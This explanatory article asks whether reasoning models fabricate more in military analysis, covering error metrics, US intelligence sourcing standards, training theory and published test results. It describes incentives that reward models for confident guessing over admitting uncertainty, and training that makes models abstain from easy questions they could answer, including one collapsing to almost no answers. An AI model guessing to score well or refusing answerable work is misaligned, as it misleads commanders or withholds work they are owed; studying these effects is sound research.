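# Do reasoning models reduce or increase fabrication in military analysis and staff work?

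## What reasoning models are, what counts as fabrication, and what military analysis requires

A language model is a program that produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words), each a likely continuation of the text before it. A reasoning model is a language model that produces intermediate steps before its answer, either because its developer trained it to or because its user switched that behaviour on. Reasoning models spread from late 2024 onwards and brought large gains in mathematics, programming and logic. Their record on simple factual questions is more mixed. OpenAI's 2025 scores on PersonQA, its set of questions about people, showed that some fabricated more than their predecessors did.

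Both results matter to armed forces because much of the work of an intelligence section or planning staff is reading and writing. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, surveyed possible uses by questioning Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a model that answers directly. They judged summarising documents and drafting text to be the most readily available uses. Copilot's own suggestions included condensing intelligence briefings, writing situation reports and looking for patterns across many sources. GPT-4 Turbo is now old, but staffs still do the same work. An invented fact in any of these products can reach a commander who has no easy way to tell it from the rest.

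### How a reasoning model differs from one that answers directly

A model that answers directly begins its answer with the first token it produces. The easiest way to make it work through the steps first is to ask for them in the prompt. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, does not change the model. Reasoning training does, by altering the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output.

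One method is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of output that passed. This works well for mathematics problems with known results and code that must pass a set of tests, but much less well for questions about an enemy's intentions, because no program can check the answer. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey of research on how such models work, credit this training with making models reason in longer chains of steps and go back over earlier ones. They also report that for DeepSeek-R1, an early and influential Chinese reasoning model, reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced badly structured text that mixed languages. DeepSeek's developers therefore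 trained the model on worked examples first, and this combination became the usual approach.

The other method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs, often including its written steps. The imitating model needs no answer-checker of its own because it learns what a good solution looks like from the other model's text. It also learns any errors the developer leaves in that text.

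Commercial models rarely differ in only one of these respects. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and developers' reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the data, the rewards and the treatment of the reasoning steps often change together, so a label such as "trained with reinforcement learning" describes a combination of changes. A difference between an older model and its reasoning successor therefore does not, on its own, show that the reasoning caused it.

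Many providers also offer a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. In *MA-Bench*, a test of military planning, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) moved five models from low to high effort, which increased the number of reasoning tokens by a factor of between ten and a hundred or more. Raising the effort gives the same model longer to work without training it further. Separate experiments are therefore needed to test whether reasoning training changes the rate of fabrication and whether longer thinking does.

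### What a user can see of the reasoning

The reasoning trace is the text of the model's intermediate steps. A provider may show all of it, show a summary, or hide it. A reader who has the full trace can inspect the steps in order and look for the one that went wrong. A summary gives only selected claims, and as Yu and colleagues note, a reader cannot establish from it what happened in the steps it leaves out. If the provider hides the trace, the reader can only check the answer against the question and the documents.

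Even a full trace is text that the model generated, and it may not be a record of the computation behind the answer. A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the answer. Checking whether each step is true does not test faithfulness, because the model may have reached its answer another way even if every step is correct. For an analyst, the steps before a conclusion are first of all more statements to verify.

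### Fabrication and the errors that resemble it

Fabrication is content that a model states as fact but that has no basis in reality or in the supplied documents. Most of the technical literature calls it hallucination. Neither word implies intent. Yu and colleagues reserve "deception" for cases with evidence of strategic concealment, and a false answer is not such evidence, even if the model repeats it.

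The term "fabrication" covers several different faults, and a hypothetical case helps distinguish them. A staff has a packet of reports on an enemy brigade across a river and asks a model for a brief.

- The brief says that the brigade's commander attended a staff college in Moscow, and he never did. This is a factual error, a claim that is false of the world.
- The brief says that, according to the packet, the brigade holds fuel for five days, and no document in the packet gives a fuel figure. This is a grounding error, a claim that the supplied documents do not support. It remains one even if the brigade happens to hold exactly five days' fuel.
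- The packet correctly reports that the brigade moves its artillery forward before every attack, and that it has now moved its artillery forward. The brief concludes that an attack is coming. Both premises are true and the inference is invalid, because the brigade may also move its guns forward for exercises.
- The packet gives the load limit of the only bridge on the route, and the brief never mentions it. This is an omission.

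A claim in a brief can be false even when the source packet supports it, or true without that support. If the packet credits the brigade with 40 tanks when it has 25, a brief that repeats the figure contains a factual error, though the model has invented nothing. If the model adds a correct detail from its training, the brief contains a grounding error but no factual error. Even though the detail is correct, an intelligence analyst usually cannot accept it, because nobody who later uses the brief can trace it to a report.

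Overstated certainty is also a grounding error. If a report calls the arrival of a fuel convoy "unconfirmed" and the brief says that the convoy arrived, the brief claims more than the packet supports. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues deduct marks for specific mistakes of this kind, such as presenting an attribution made with moderate confidence as established.

How confidently a checker can call a claim an error depends on the task. If the staff was told to use only the packet, any claim the packet doesn't support is an error. In an open search, Yu and colleagues stress that a claim for which the checker finds no source remains unknown, neither verified nor disproved. Much of what intelligence analysts want to know about an adversary stays unknown for years.

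Omissions are the hardest of these faults to catch by reading, since there is no wrong sentence to find. To count them, someone must first write down what a competent brief would contain. Omissions also complicate any claim that a model has become more reliable, because a model can fabricate less by writing less.

An abstention is declining to give a specific answer or saying that the answer is not known. Unlike an omission, it shows the reader where the gap is.

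### Three ways to count wrong answers

Tests of factual recall mostly use short questions, and each answer falls into one of three groups. Let *C* be the number of correct answers, *W* the number of wrong ones and *A* the number of abstentions. Three different rates then go by names such as "hallucination rate":

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{W}{C + W + A}$$

$$\text{error rate per attempt} = \frac{W}{C + W}$$

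$$\text{wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate} = \frac{W}{W + A}$$

The error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions. The error rate per attempt excludes abstentions from that total, and the wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate excludes correct answers. Three hypothetical models, each given 100 questions, show how much these rates can differ.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate | Error rate per attempt | Wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate |
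|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| Bold | 50 | 30 | 20 | 30% | 37.5% | 60% |
| Well-informed | 75 | 15 | 10 | 15% | 16.7% | 60% |

The bold model has a worse error rate than the cautious one because it gives more wrong answers, but a better error rate per attempt because each answer it gives is more likely to be right. A developer could honestly report either figure, and the two would leave opposite impressions. The well-informed model beats the cautious one on both of those rates but does much worse on the last, which covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. On those questions, the well-informed model guesses six times in ten and the cautious model one time in four.

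Which rate matters depends on the use. An analyst who already has an answer from the model wants the error rate per attempt. A section that sends a model a thousand questions a week and must correct the mistakes wants the error rate. The wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate shows whether a model's abstentions can serve as a warning, but not how often the model fails. A model that never abstains and gets one question in a thousand wrong scores 100 percent on it. None of the three rates measures omissions in a long brief, and all of them require questions with known answers.

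### Four kinds of analytic task

Staff work makes at least four different demands on a model, and a result on one of them is weak evidence about the others.

The first is recalling a fact from memory, as when an analyst asks for a foreign commander's biography without supplying any documents. The model can answer only from what it retained from training. The typical fault is a factual error, and the analyst has nothing at hand that would reveal it.

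Extraction means finding a fact in a packet of documents and copying it unchanged. For example, if the engineers' report gives a bridge's load limit as 30 tonnes, the model has to reproduce that figure. Anyone with the report can check the result.

Combining several reports also requires drawing inferences across them. Another document in the packet says the brigade's tanks weigh 45 tonnes each. Neither document states that the tanks cannot use the bridge, but this follows from the two figures together. A brief that lists the figures in separate sections without connecting them omits what the commander needed. Inferences made at this stage can be invalid even when all the facts they rely on are correct.

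The remaining kind is judging what no report states, such as whether the brigade intends to cross at all, or what the commander would have to learn before deciding whether to defend the bank or withdraw from it. No document holds the answer, so the lack of a sentence to cite is not a flaw in itself. Support for a judgment comes from the evidence and argument that lead to it. The judgment becomes fabrication when the brief presents it as something a source reported.

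Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues grade the last three kinds separately, sorting each item on their marking lists by whether one document states it, several facts together yield it, or the planner must infer it. Recall from memory is not a separate category in their test, since every model receives a packet. Recall can still affect the answers, because the scenarios are synthetic but use real countries and actors that feature heavily in training data.

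### What US standards require a product to show

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, sets their standards for analysis in numbered directives. The main one is *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community website. Of the directive's nine rules of tradecraft, those on sources, uncertainty and assumptions are the most relevant to fabrication.

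The analyst must describe the quality and credibility of the sources behind a judgment, including their age, their access to the facts and the possibility of deliberate deception. The analyst must also express the likelihood of an event in fixed terms with set ranges. For example, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Confidence refers separately to the strength of the basis for a judgment, and an analyst may not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The product must clearly distinguish the underlying information, the assumptions that frame the argument, and the conclusions. If an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst must state it and explain what follows if it is wrong.

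Under the directive, analysts must also identify important gaps in their information and weigh alternative explanations, but they should not avoid difficult judgments merely to lower the risk of error. A model that abstained whenever the evidence was incomplete would fail this standard, even though it would fabricate very little.

ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets the rules for citation. The Federation of American Scientists dates it to 22 January 2015. It covers designated types of product that an agency sends to readers outside itself. The analyst must add a numbered endnote each time the text cites a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. The endnote should point to the most original source available and must identify it precisely enough for a reader to find and retrieve it. ODNI also strongly encourages a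 summary of the source base that covers its strengths and weaknesses, the most important sources, and where sources corroborate or contradict each other. In December 2024, ODNI added a standard for citing public and commercial information, which Federal News Network reported also covers services that run on artificial intelligence.

A reasoning trace does not meet these requirements by itself. A trace may contain the step "the brigade received fuel on Tuesday, so it can move", which reads like evidence, but Directive 206 requires an endnote that leads to a report of the fuel delivery. The retrieval rule offers some protection against an invented report, but only if a reader tries to fetch the report and fails to find it.

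Planning staffs follow military doctrine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Joint Publications Planning Series*, name *Joint Planning* (JP 5-0) as the keystone document for planning, and they describe doctrine in general as official advice that leaves the commander's judgment paramount. The part of the process that matters most here is mission analysis, in which a staff states the problem before it proposes any course of action. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, working from the 2020 edition, outline what the staff must produce:

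- the tasks that higher headquarters specified, the further tasks that these imply, and the ones essential to success;
- the constraints and restraints, meaning what the force must do and what it must not do;
- the facts on which the staff can rely, and the assumptions it must make to go on planning;
- the information that the commander still needs before deciding;
- the risks to the mission and to the force;
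- a restatement of the mission in one sentence.

Fabrication does the most harm in this scheme when it presents an assumption as a fact. A staff often has to assume, for example, that a bridge will still be standing in three days. Declaring the assumption lets everyone know to monitor it, and the staff can request reconnaissance and prepare an alternative route. But if a model's brief lists it as a fact, nobody has a reason to send reconnaissance, and each later step of the plan depends on the bridge.

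## Theory: why training a model to reason could raise or lower fabrication

A model that lists an assumption as a fact is producing the kind of text its training made likely, so most theories of fabrication start from how developers train and grade models. Some give reasons to expect reasoning models to fabricate more and others less, and both kinds of mechanism can operate in the same model at once.

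### Why grading can reward a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a theoretical paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. They prove that, under idealised conditions, a model that fits its training text well will have an error rate on such facts at least about equal to the share of them that appear only once in that text. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should invent at least 20 percent of birthdays. The dates in an obscure brigade commander's career are much like birthdays in this respect, and reasoning cannot recover a date that the model never learned.

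Later training could teach the model to say that it does not know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit at most. So a developer who wants a high score has a reason to build a model that always guesses.

The size of the incentive follows from a short calculation. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −*k* for a wrong answer, and let *p* be the chance that the model's best answer is right. The expected score for answering is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), and answering pays only when this exceeds the 0 points for abstaining:

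$$p - k(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With *k* = 0, as in most benchmarks, the threshold is zero and any guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the paper for general readers, gives the example of a model asked for someone's birthday. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. With *k* = 3, the threshold is 3/4. A model that is 60 percent sure should abstain, because answering would earn −0.6 points on average (0.6 − 3 × 0.4), while one that is 80 percent sure should answer and expect 0.2 points.

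Kalai and colleagues express the same rule by starting with a confidence threshold *t* and setting the penalty for a wrong answer at *t*/(1 − *t*). (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) They propose stating the threshold in every test's instructions, which matters because the right threshold depends on the use. A planning staff that needs a bridge's load limit might want 90 percent confidence, which corresponds to a penalty of 9, while an analyst collecting leads to check would accept much less.

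The calculation describes an ideal test-taker. It applies to a real model only if the model has a usable estimate of its own chance of being right and training moves it towards the best-scoring behaviour, which does not always happen. Benchmarks also affect behaviour only indirectly, because they measure finished models, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause fabrication. Grading affects reasoning models more directly, because reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and this reward is used to update the model's parameters.

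Even so, the argument applies to any model graded this way, whether or not it reasons. It better explains why models still guess after training than why reasoning would make them guess more. OpenAI illustrates it with two small reasoning models that were almost equally accurate on short factual questions, though one gave almost three times as many wrong answers because it hardly ever abstained. Yu and colleagues find reasonably good support across studies for the general claim that rewards favour answering. They add that nobody has yet run the decisive experiment, which would train copies of one model with different rewards, hold everything else fixed, and count both false answers and needless abstentions.

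### Training on final answers alone

Li and Ng (2025) argue in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, published at NeurIPS as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, that reinforcement learning adds its own causes of fabrication. They report higher error rates in several reasoning models than in their counterparts and offer a mathematical analysis to explain the difference. The analysis assumes the usual reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, which does not penalize an invented fact in the reasoning trace if the final answer is correct.

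At each training step the model attempts a question, and the training program computes a gradient, the change in the parameters that would make that attempt more likely. It multiplies the gradient by the reward. A correct attempt therefore produces an update and a wrong one produces none. If *p* is the chance of a correct attempt, the variance of the update *g* is on the order of

$$\operatorname{Var}(g) \approx p(1-p)\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\rVert^2$$

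where the last factor is the squared size of the update that a correct answer *y\** to question *x* would produce. Li and Ng call this variance extremely high when *p* is small. Their formula does not quite bear that out, because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at one half and shrinks towards zero as *p* falls. What grows is the spread relative to the average update, which equals √((1 − *p*)/*p*). It is 1 when the model succeeds half the time and about 10 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. On a hard question, then, the model learns nothing from a long run of failures and then takes one outsized jump.

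That part of the argument is sound, but noisy updates might only slow learning. Li and Ng do not show that the noise biases a model towards false statements in particular, and developers can reduce the noise by averaging over many attempts at each question.

Their next argument concerns entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs:

$$H = -\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log \pi(y\mid x)$$

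Entropy is zero when the model always gives the same output and rises as its outputs become more varied. Li and Ng conclude that training must keep entropy above some minimum, because a model has to keep trying different answers to a hard question to find one that is rewarded. A model trained this way might name a different brigade commander each time an analyst asked. However, Li and Ng assume the minimum level of exploration rather than derive it from the reward, which weakens their argument. A model could also explore during training and answer more consistently later, and some of the variety may be different wordings of the same true fact.

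The last part of the analysis deals with what Li and Ng call spurious local optima. Suppose the model gives one particular wrong answer to a question every time. It never earns a reward, every update is zero, and training leaves it where it is:

$$\pi_\theta(y_{\text{false}}\mid x) = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nabla_\theta J = 0$$

Here *J* is the expected reward. Strictly, this holds only if the model has no chance of producing the correct answer. A real model keeps some small chance, so it could still learn the correct answer, though perhaps only after a very long time. The argument also explains only why training fails to remove an existing error, not why it would create a new one. It is hard to reconcile with the entropy argument, because a model cannot keep varying its answer to a question while it is stuck on one answer. Each effect could occur on different questions or at different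 stages of training, but the analysis doesn't show which is stronger or how large either is.

The theory therefore offers plausible causes but no estimate of their strength. Experiments have not provided one either. Yu and colleagues examined 58 sources and found none that establishes, under matched conditions, that a specified change improves a model's reasoning while making it less reliable on facts.

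### How errors build up over many steps

A simpler argument needs no theory of training. A reasoning model writes more statements than a model that answers directly, and each one can be wrong. Suppose a staff asks whether an enemy brigade can cross a river by Friday, and the trace makes 20 claims about vehicles, fuel, routes and the bridge. If each claim is right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is

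$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

Nearly one trace in five then contains at least one false claim. If the model rereads its work and correctly repairs half of its errors, each claim is right 99.5 percent of the time, and the chance that all 20 are right rises to 0.995²⁰, or about 90 percent. But checking adds steps, and those steps contain claims too. If the model writes 40 claims and repairs half its errors, the chance that all are right is about 82 percent, the same as with 20 claims and no check. Longer reasoning can therefore help or hurt, depending on how many claims it adds and how many errors it corrects.

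Real steps are not independent, because later claims build on earlier ones. At the extreme, all 20 claims about the crossing could depend on one date and all be false if the model misread it. The chance that every claim is right would then be 99 percent instead of 82, though the average number of false claims per trace would still be 0.2. A misread date would be worse for a reader than scattered errors, because 20 false claims that agree with each other look like corroboration.

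A model that rereads its estimate while still relying on the false date will probably approve the estimate. Yu and colleagues note that a self-check can repeat a shared false premise, whereas independent evidence can stop the premise from spreading. Some errors do no harm because the model raises an idea but doesn't use it later.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked at whether correct answers depended on correct facts in real reasoning traces. The researchers, from Google Research and the Technion, ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, 100 times on each of 2,000 short factual questions. The same model, with web search switched on, then checked the facts in each trace. On one set of simple questions built from templates, 71.1 percent of the traces whose facts were all true ended in a correct answer, compared with 32.2 percent of the traces with at least one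 false fact. On a harder set, the figures were 41.4 and 26.4 percent.

Hard questions could produce both false facts in the reasoning and wrong answers, without either causing the other. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces for the same question, and those containing false facts still led to wrong answers more often. This is still a correlation because, as Yu and colleagues point out, nobody deliberately inserted the false facts, so some other property of those traces might explain the wrong answers. Yu and colleagues grade the evidence that unchecked claims accumulate in longer traces as limited or mixed.

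### How thinking could lower fabrication

*Thinking to Recall*, however, mainly found that thinking let models reach facts they almost never produced without it, even on questions that needed no chain of deductions. Gekhman and colleagues tested why by replacing the reasoning trace with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on the template questions rose from 45.7 percent without thinking to 55.4 percent with this filler. Apparently the model used the extra tokens for computation, regardless of what they contained. The benefit had a limit, though, and on the harder questions it declined once the filler passed about 2,000 tokens.

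The content of real traces added more. The researchers extracted the related facts from a trace, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking switched off. The model then recovered most of the gain from thinking. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but the right one when it first listed the other nine. Recalling a list of past commanders might similarly help a model answer an analyst's question about a brigade's current commander, provided that the list is true.

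Thinking also improves recall in newer models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon et al., 2026) reports that it raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular ones by 11.3, and that frontier models could recall 10 to 20 percent of facts only by thinking. Intelligence work often requires rare facts. Models don't fully use this ability by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that telling a reasoning model to think step by step improved its recall by about one percentage point, and that reinforcement learning could improve it further.

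Better recall lowers fabrication only if the newly found correct answers replace wrong ones, because replacing abstentions leaves the number of wrong answers the same. Part of the evidence also comes from a generous measure that counts a question as solved if any of up to 100 attempts is right, whereas a staff officer normally sees only one attempt.

Writing out the steps can also expose an error of procedure. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model that answers directly, how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, spelled the word out and counted one. The model receives text in multi-letter tokens, so spelling the word out gave it separate letters to count. In a staff packet, writing a bridge's 30-tonne limit next to a tank's 45-tonne weight gives the model a similar chance to detect the conflict.

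A reasoning trace may also reveal uncertainty. Gekhman and colleagues observed that traces often list several candidate answers, and a model that has considered three names for a commander has grounds to abstain or report the doubt. OpenAI argues that recognizing one's limits can be easier than answering correctly. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can immediately say so. The company also states that GPT-5 fabricates less than earlier models, "especially when reasoning", though it is describing its own product. But Yu and colleagues cite work in which models acknowledged a contradiction and left it unresolved. Whether a model reports its doubts to the reader depends largely on whether its training rewarded it for doing so.

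### Rewards for true steps, abstention and honest confidence

Li and Ng's own remedy pays for the steps as well as the answer. Their training program splits the trace into sentences, and a checking model compares each with reference passages. A sentence earns 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. For a trace of *N* sentences *z*, the total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{factuality}}(z_j)$$

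The program also corrects the credit for individual sentences. Ordinarily, training makes every token in a successful attempt more likely and every token in a failed one less likely. Li and Ng reverse this for contradicted sentences in successful attempts and supported sentences in failed ones. The model therefore no longer learns to repeat a false step that happened to precede a right answer.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions paired with Wikipedia passages. Its accuracy at telling true answers from fabricated ones rose from 48 to 83 percent, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 35.7 to 75.5 percent. Some of that gain must come from the extra training data. But the model trained on factual steps also did better on both tests than a copy trained on the same data and rewarded only for final answers, which is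 a fairer comparison. So reasoning training can improve both mathematics and factual reliability, at least in a small model.

The reward penalises claims that contradict the sources but not invented claims that the sources don't address, which are the more common worry in intelligence work with a packet of reports. For example, if a trace claims that a brigade has fuel for five days and no passage mentions fuel, the claim scores 0, the same as a harmless connecting phrase.

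Other developers reward abstention. The simplest version gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the model is 50 percent confident. Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that this treats every question as equally difficult. Their reward for abstaining varies with the model's success on each question, from 1 when all its attempts fail to −1 when all succeed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of models that search for information, similarly gives a larger reward for refusing a question that the model would probably get wrong, with an adjustment to discourage refusing too often. Apart from that adjustment, both designs keep the break-even point at 50 percent. They strengthen the incentives to abstain below it and to answer above it, but a staff that needs 90 percent confidence would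 have to set the rewards differently.

Results from such training are encouraging, though they don't always match what the threshold rule predicts. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tested a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, under which a model that perfectly maximised its score would never risk an answer. But the trained model, Qwen3-8B, abstained on 55.2 percent of one set of factual questions and 27.5 percent of a set of difficult science questions, and answered the rest. According to the researchers, keeping its confident correct answers let the model earn the reward with the least change in behaviour.

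Training can also make a model abstain too often. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found that fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 led to heavy abstention early in training, from which the model did not recover. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen. Let *a* be the probability that the model answers at all. Training changes *a* through the reward and through a standard penalty for drifting from the original model, which should pull *a* back if it falls. Both effects are multiplied by *a*(1 − *a*). If the training questions are so hard that answering all of them loses points on average, *a* falls toward zero, both effects shrink, and the model keeps abstaining.

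In an August 2026 experiment, Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of easy and hard questions. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering, measured across 500 easy questions, fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer, it still got 94 to 97 percent of its attempts right. Removing the reward signal from only the hard questions prevented the collapse, so penalties for errors on hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed and began to recover only after more than 6,000 steps.

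Che and colleagues found the opposite failure in a common training method that scores each attempt relative to a group of attempts at the same question. When answers are rare, a group usually contains at most one, and the method's rescaling removes the effect of the penalty's size. If a designer sets *k* at 4.5 so that the model answers only when it is at least 82 percent sure, the method trains it as if *k* were 1. The model then learns to answer when it is between 50 and 82 percent sure, which the penalty was meant to prevent.

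Their repair is to make the model answer every training question and attach a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. With *Y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

The squared term, known as the Brier score, is best on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. If training used only this term, a model that gets a question right less than half the time could score better by giving reliably wrong answers with very low stated confidence. The added reward for correct answers removes that incentive. After training, the user chooses a confidence threshold, and the system withholds any answer below it.

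On the smaller model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47 to about 80 percent and accuracy from 43 to 69 percent. A single run on the larger model ended with 98 percent answered and 94 percent accuracy. This would suit a headquarters, which could require 90 percent confidence for a bridge's load limit and 50 percent for a lead to follow up, without retraining the model. But Che and colleagues tested only short questions with known answers, and they used a separate tool to read the confidence from the model's internal state. They did not test whether the model could state its confidence as reliably in its own text, where an analyst would see it.

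## Tests of factual recall: what developers and independent testers report

The PersonQA scores come from OpenAI (2025), in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*. A system card is a developer's report on how a new model behaved in safety tests. This one, published on 16 April 2025, compares two new models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, with an earlier one, o1. All three are reasoning models, so the comparison cannot show that reasoning caused the rise in fabrication from one model to the next.

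### PersonQA and the extra claims made by o3

OpenAI checks PersonQA answers against publicly available facts. It does not state in the card how many questions it asked, how it graded the answers or whether the models could search the web. It gives two rates for each model, accuracy and "hallucination rate". The last two columns below are calculated from these rates, assuming both are shares of all questions.

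| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Error rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

For example, o1 answered 47 of every 100 questions correctly and 16 incorrectly, so about 25 percent of its 63 attempts were wrong.

The two rates may not both be shares of all questions, because OpenAI describes PersonQA as a measure of accuracy "on attempted answers". If both were shares of attempts, they would add up to about 100 percent, but o1's add up to 63. The hallucination rate alone could still be a share of attempts. However, when OpenAI later published a full breakdown of o4-mini's answers on another test, it divided everything by the total number of questions, so both PersonQA rates are probably shares of all questions too. If the hallucination rate is instead a share of attempts, the error rates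 per attempt are the published 16, 33 and 48 percent. The three models rank in the same order either way.

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly, since smaller models know less about the world. It found the difference between o1 and o3 harder to explain. It observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produces more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones, and called for more research into the cause.

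Answering more often accounts for less than half of the increase in wrong answers from o1 to o3. Per 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. At o1's error rate per attempt, o3 would have given about 23 wrong answers, but it gave 33. This doesn't mean that o3 knew less than o1, because it also got more questions right. The questions that o1 skipped were probably harder, and a model that attempts harder questions will get more of them wrong.

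Whether o3's additional correct answers are worth its additional wrong ones depends on how much an error matters. Under the scoring rule from the theory of guessing, in which each wrong answer loses *k* points, o1 scores 47 − 16*k* and o3 scores 59 − 33*k*. The scores are equal when *k* is about 0.7, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 41 percent. A staff that wants answers only when the model is more likely right than wrong would have done better with o1, although o3 scores much higher on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers.

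On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions on many subjects, the gap was smaller. The o1 model got 47 percent right and 44 percent wrong, and o3 got 49 percent right and 51 percent wrong. OpenAI called this difference minor. The o4-mini model got 20 percent right and 79 percent wrong.

On another test in the same card, o3 was more careful than o1. OpenAI showed the models pictures and asked for conclusions that the pictures could not support, such as what job a woman has or which person is more dangerous. On the harder version, o3 correctly declined 92 percent of the time and o1 82 percent. OpenAI had specifically trained its models to refuse such requests, so the result is weak evidence of how they treat facts they are unsure of. Still, it shows that a model's readiness to answer can rise on one kind of question and fall on another.

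These scores are now history. On its web copy of the card, OpenAI marks the system as no longer in production.

### Two reasoning models that differ mainly in abstaining

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues published a breakdown of SimpleQA answers from the two small reasoning models they used as an example, o4-mini and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
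| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong (error rate) | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Error rate per attempt | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate | 33% | 99% |

The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, does better on all three error rates and slightly worse on accuracy. In every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 51 that gpt-5-thinking-mini left unanswered, but it was almost purely guessing on those, giving 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones.

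Both models reason before answering, so reasoning alone does not determine how often a model fabricates. A developer can cut wrong answers by two thirds from one reasoning model to the next and lose almost no correct ones. OpenAI may have made other changes between the two models, but most of the improvement came from the later model declining to answer more often.

When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was still wrong more often than right. SimpleQA is deliberately hard and the model is small, but the result shows that a model can abstain on half the questions and remain unreliable on the rest.

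### OpenAI's tests of Claude

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, each ran their own safety tests on the other's systems. OpenAI (2025) reported its results in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. It compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, usually with reasoning switched on, to o3, o4-mini and two models that answer directly, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

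For one of the tests, OpenAI took structured records about people from Wikidata, a public database, and put names into templates. Some templates asked for one detail, such as the date to enter in a person's encyclopedia infobox, and others asked for a short biography. The records covered birth dates, citizenship, spouses and doctoral advisers. The models had no search tools and could decline to answer. A single wrong detail made the whole response count as a hallucination.

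The Claude models gave very few wrong responses because they refused almost ten times as often as o3 and o4-mini. Their refusals reached 70 percent across the hallucination tests. OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses, but also more wrong ones. GPT-4o did best of all, and GPT-4.1 also beat both of OpenAI's reasoning models.

That last result is the closest thing to evidence in OpenAI's own reports that its 2025 reasoning models fabricated more than its direct ones. It is weak evidence about reasoning itself, because the models also differed in size, data and training. Another possible cause, OpenAI suggests, is that it optimised its models assuming they could browse, so testing them without a browser put them in an unfamiliar situation. It reports that all of them score extremely well on such questions when they can browse. The low scores on PersonQA suggest that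 the models had no search there either.

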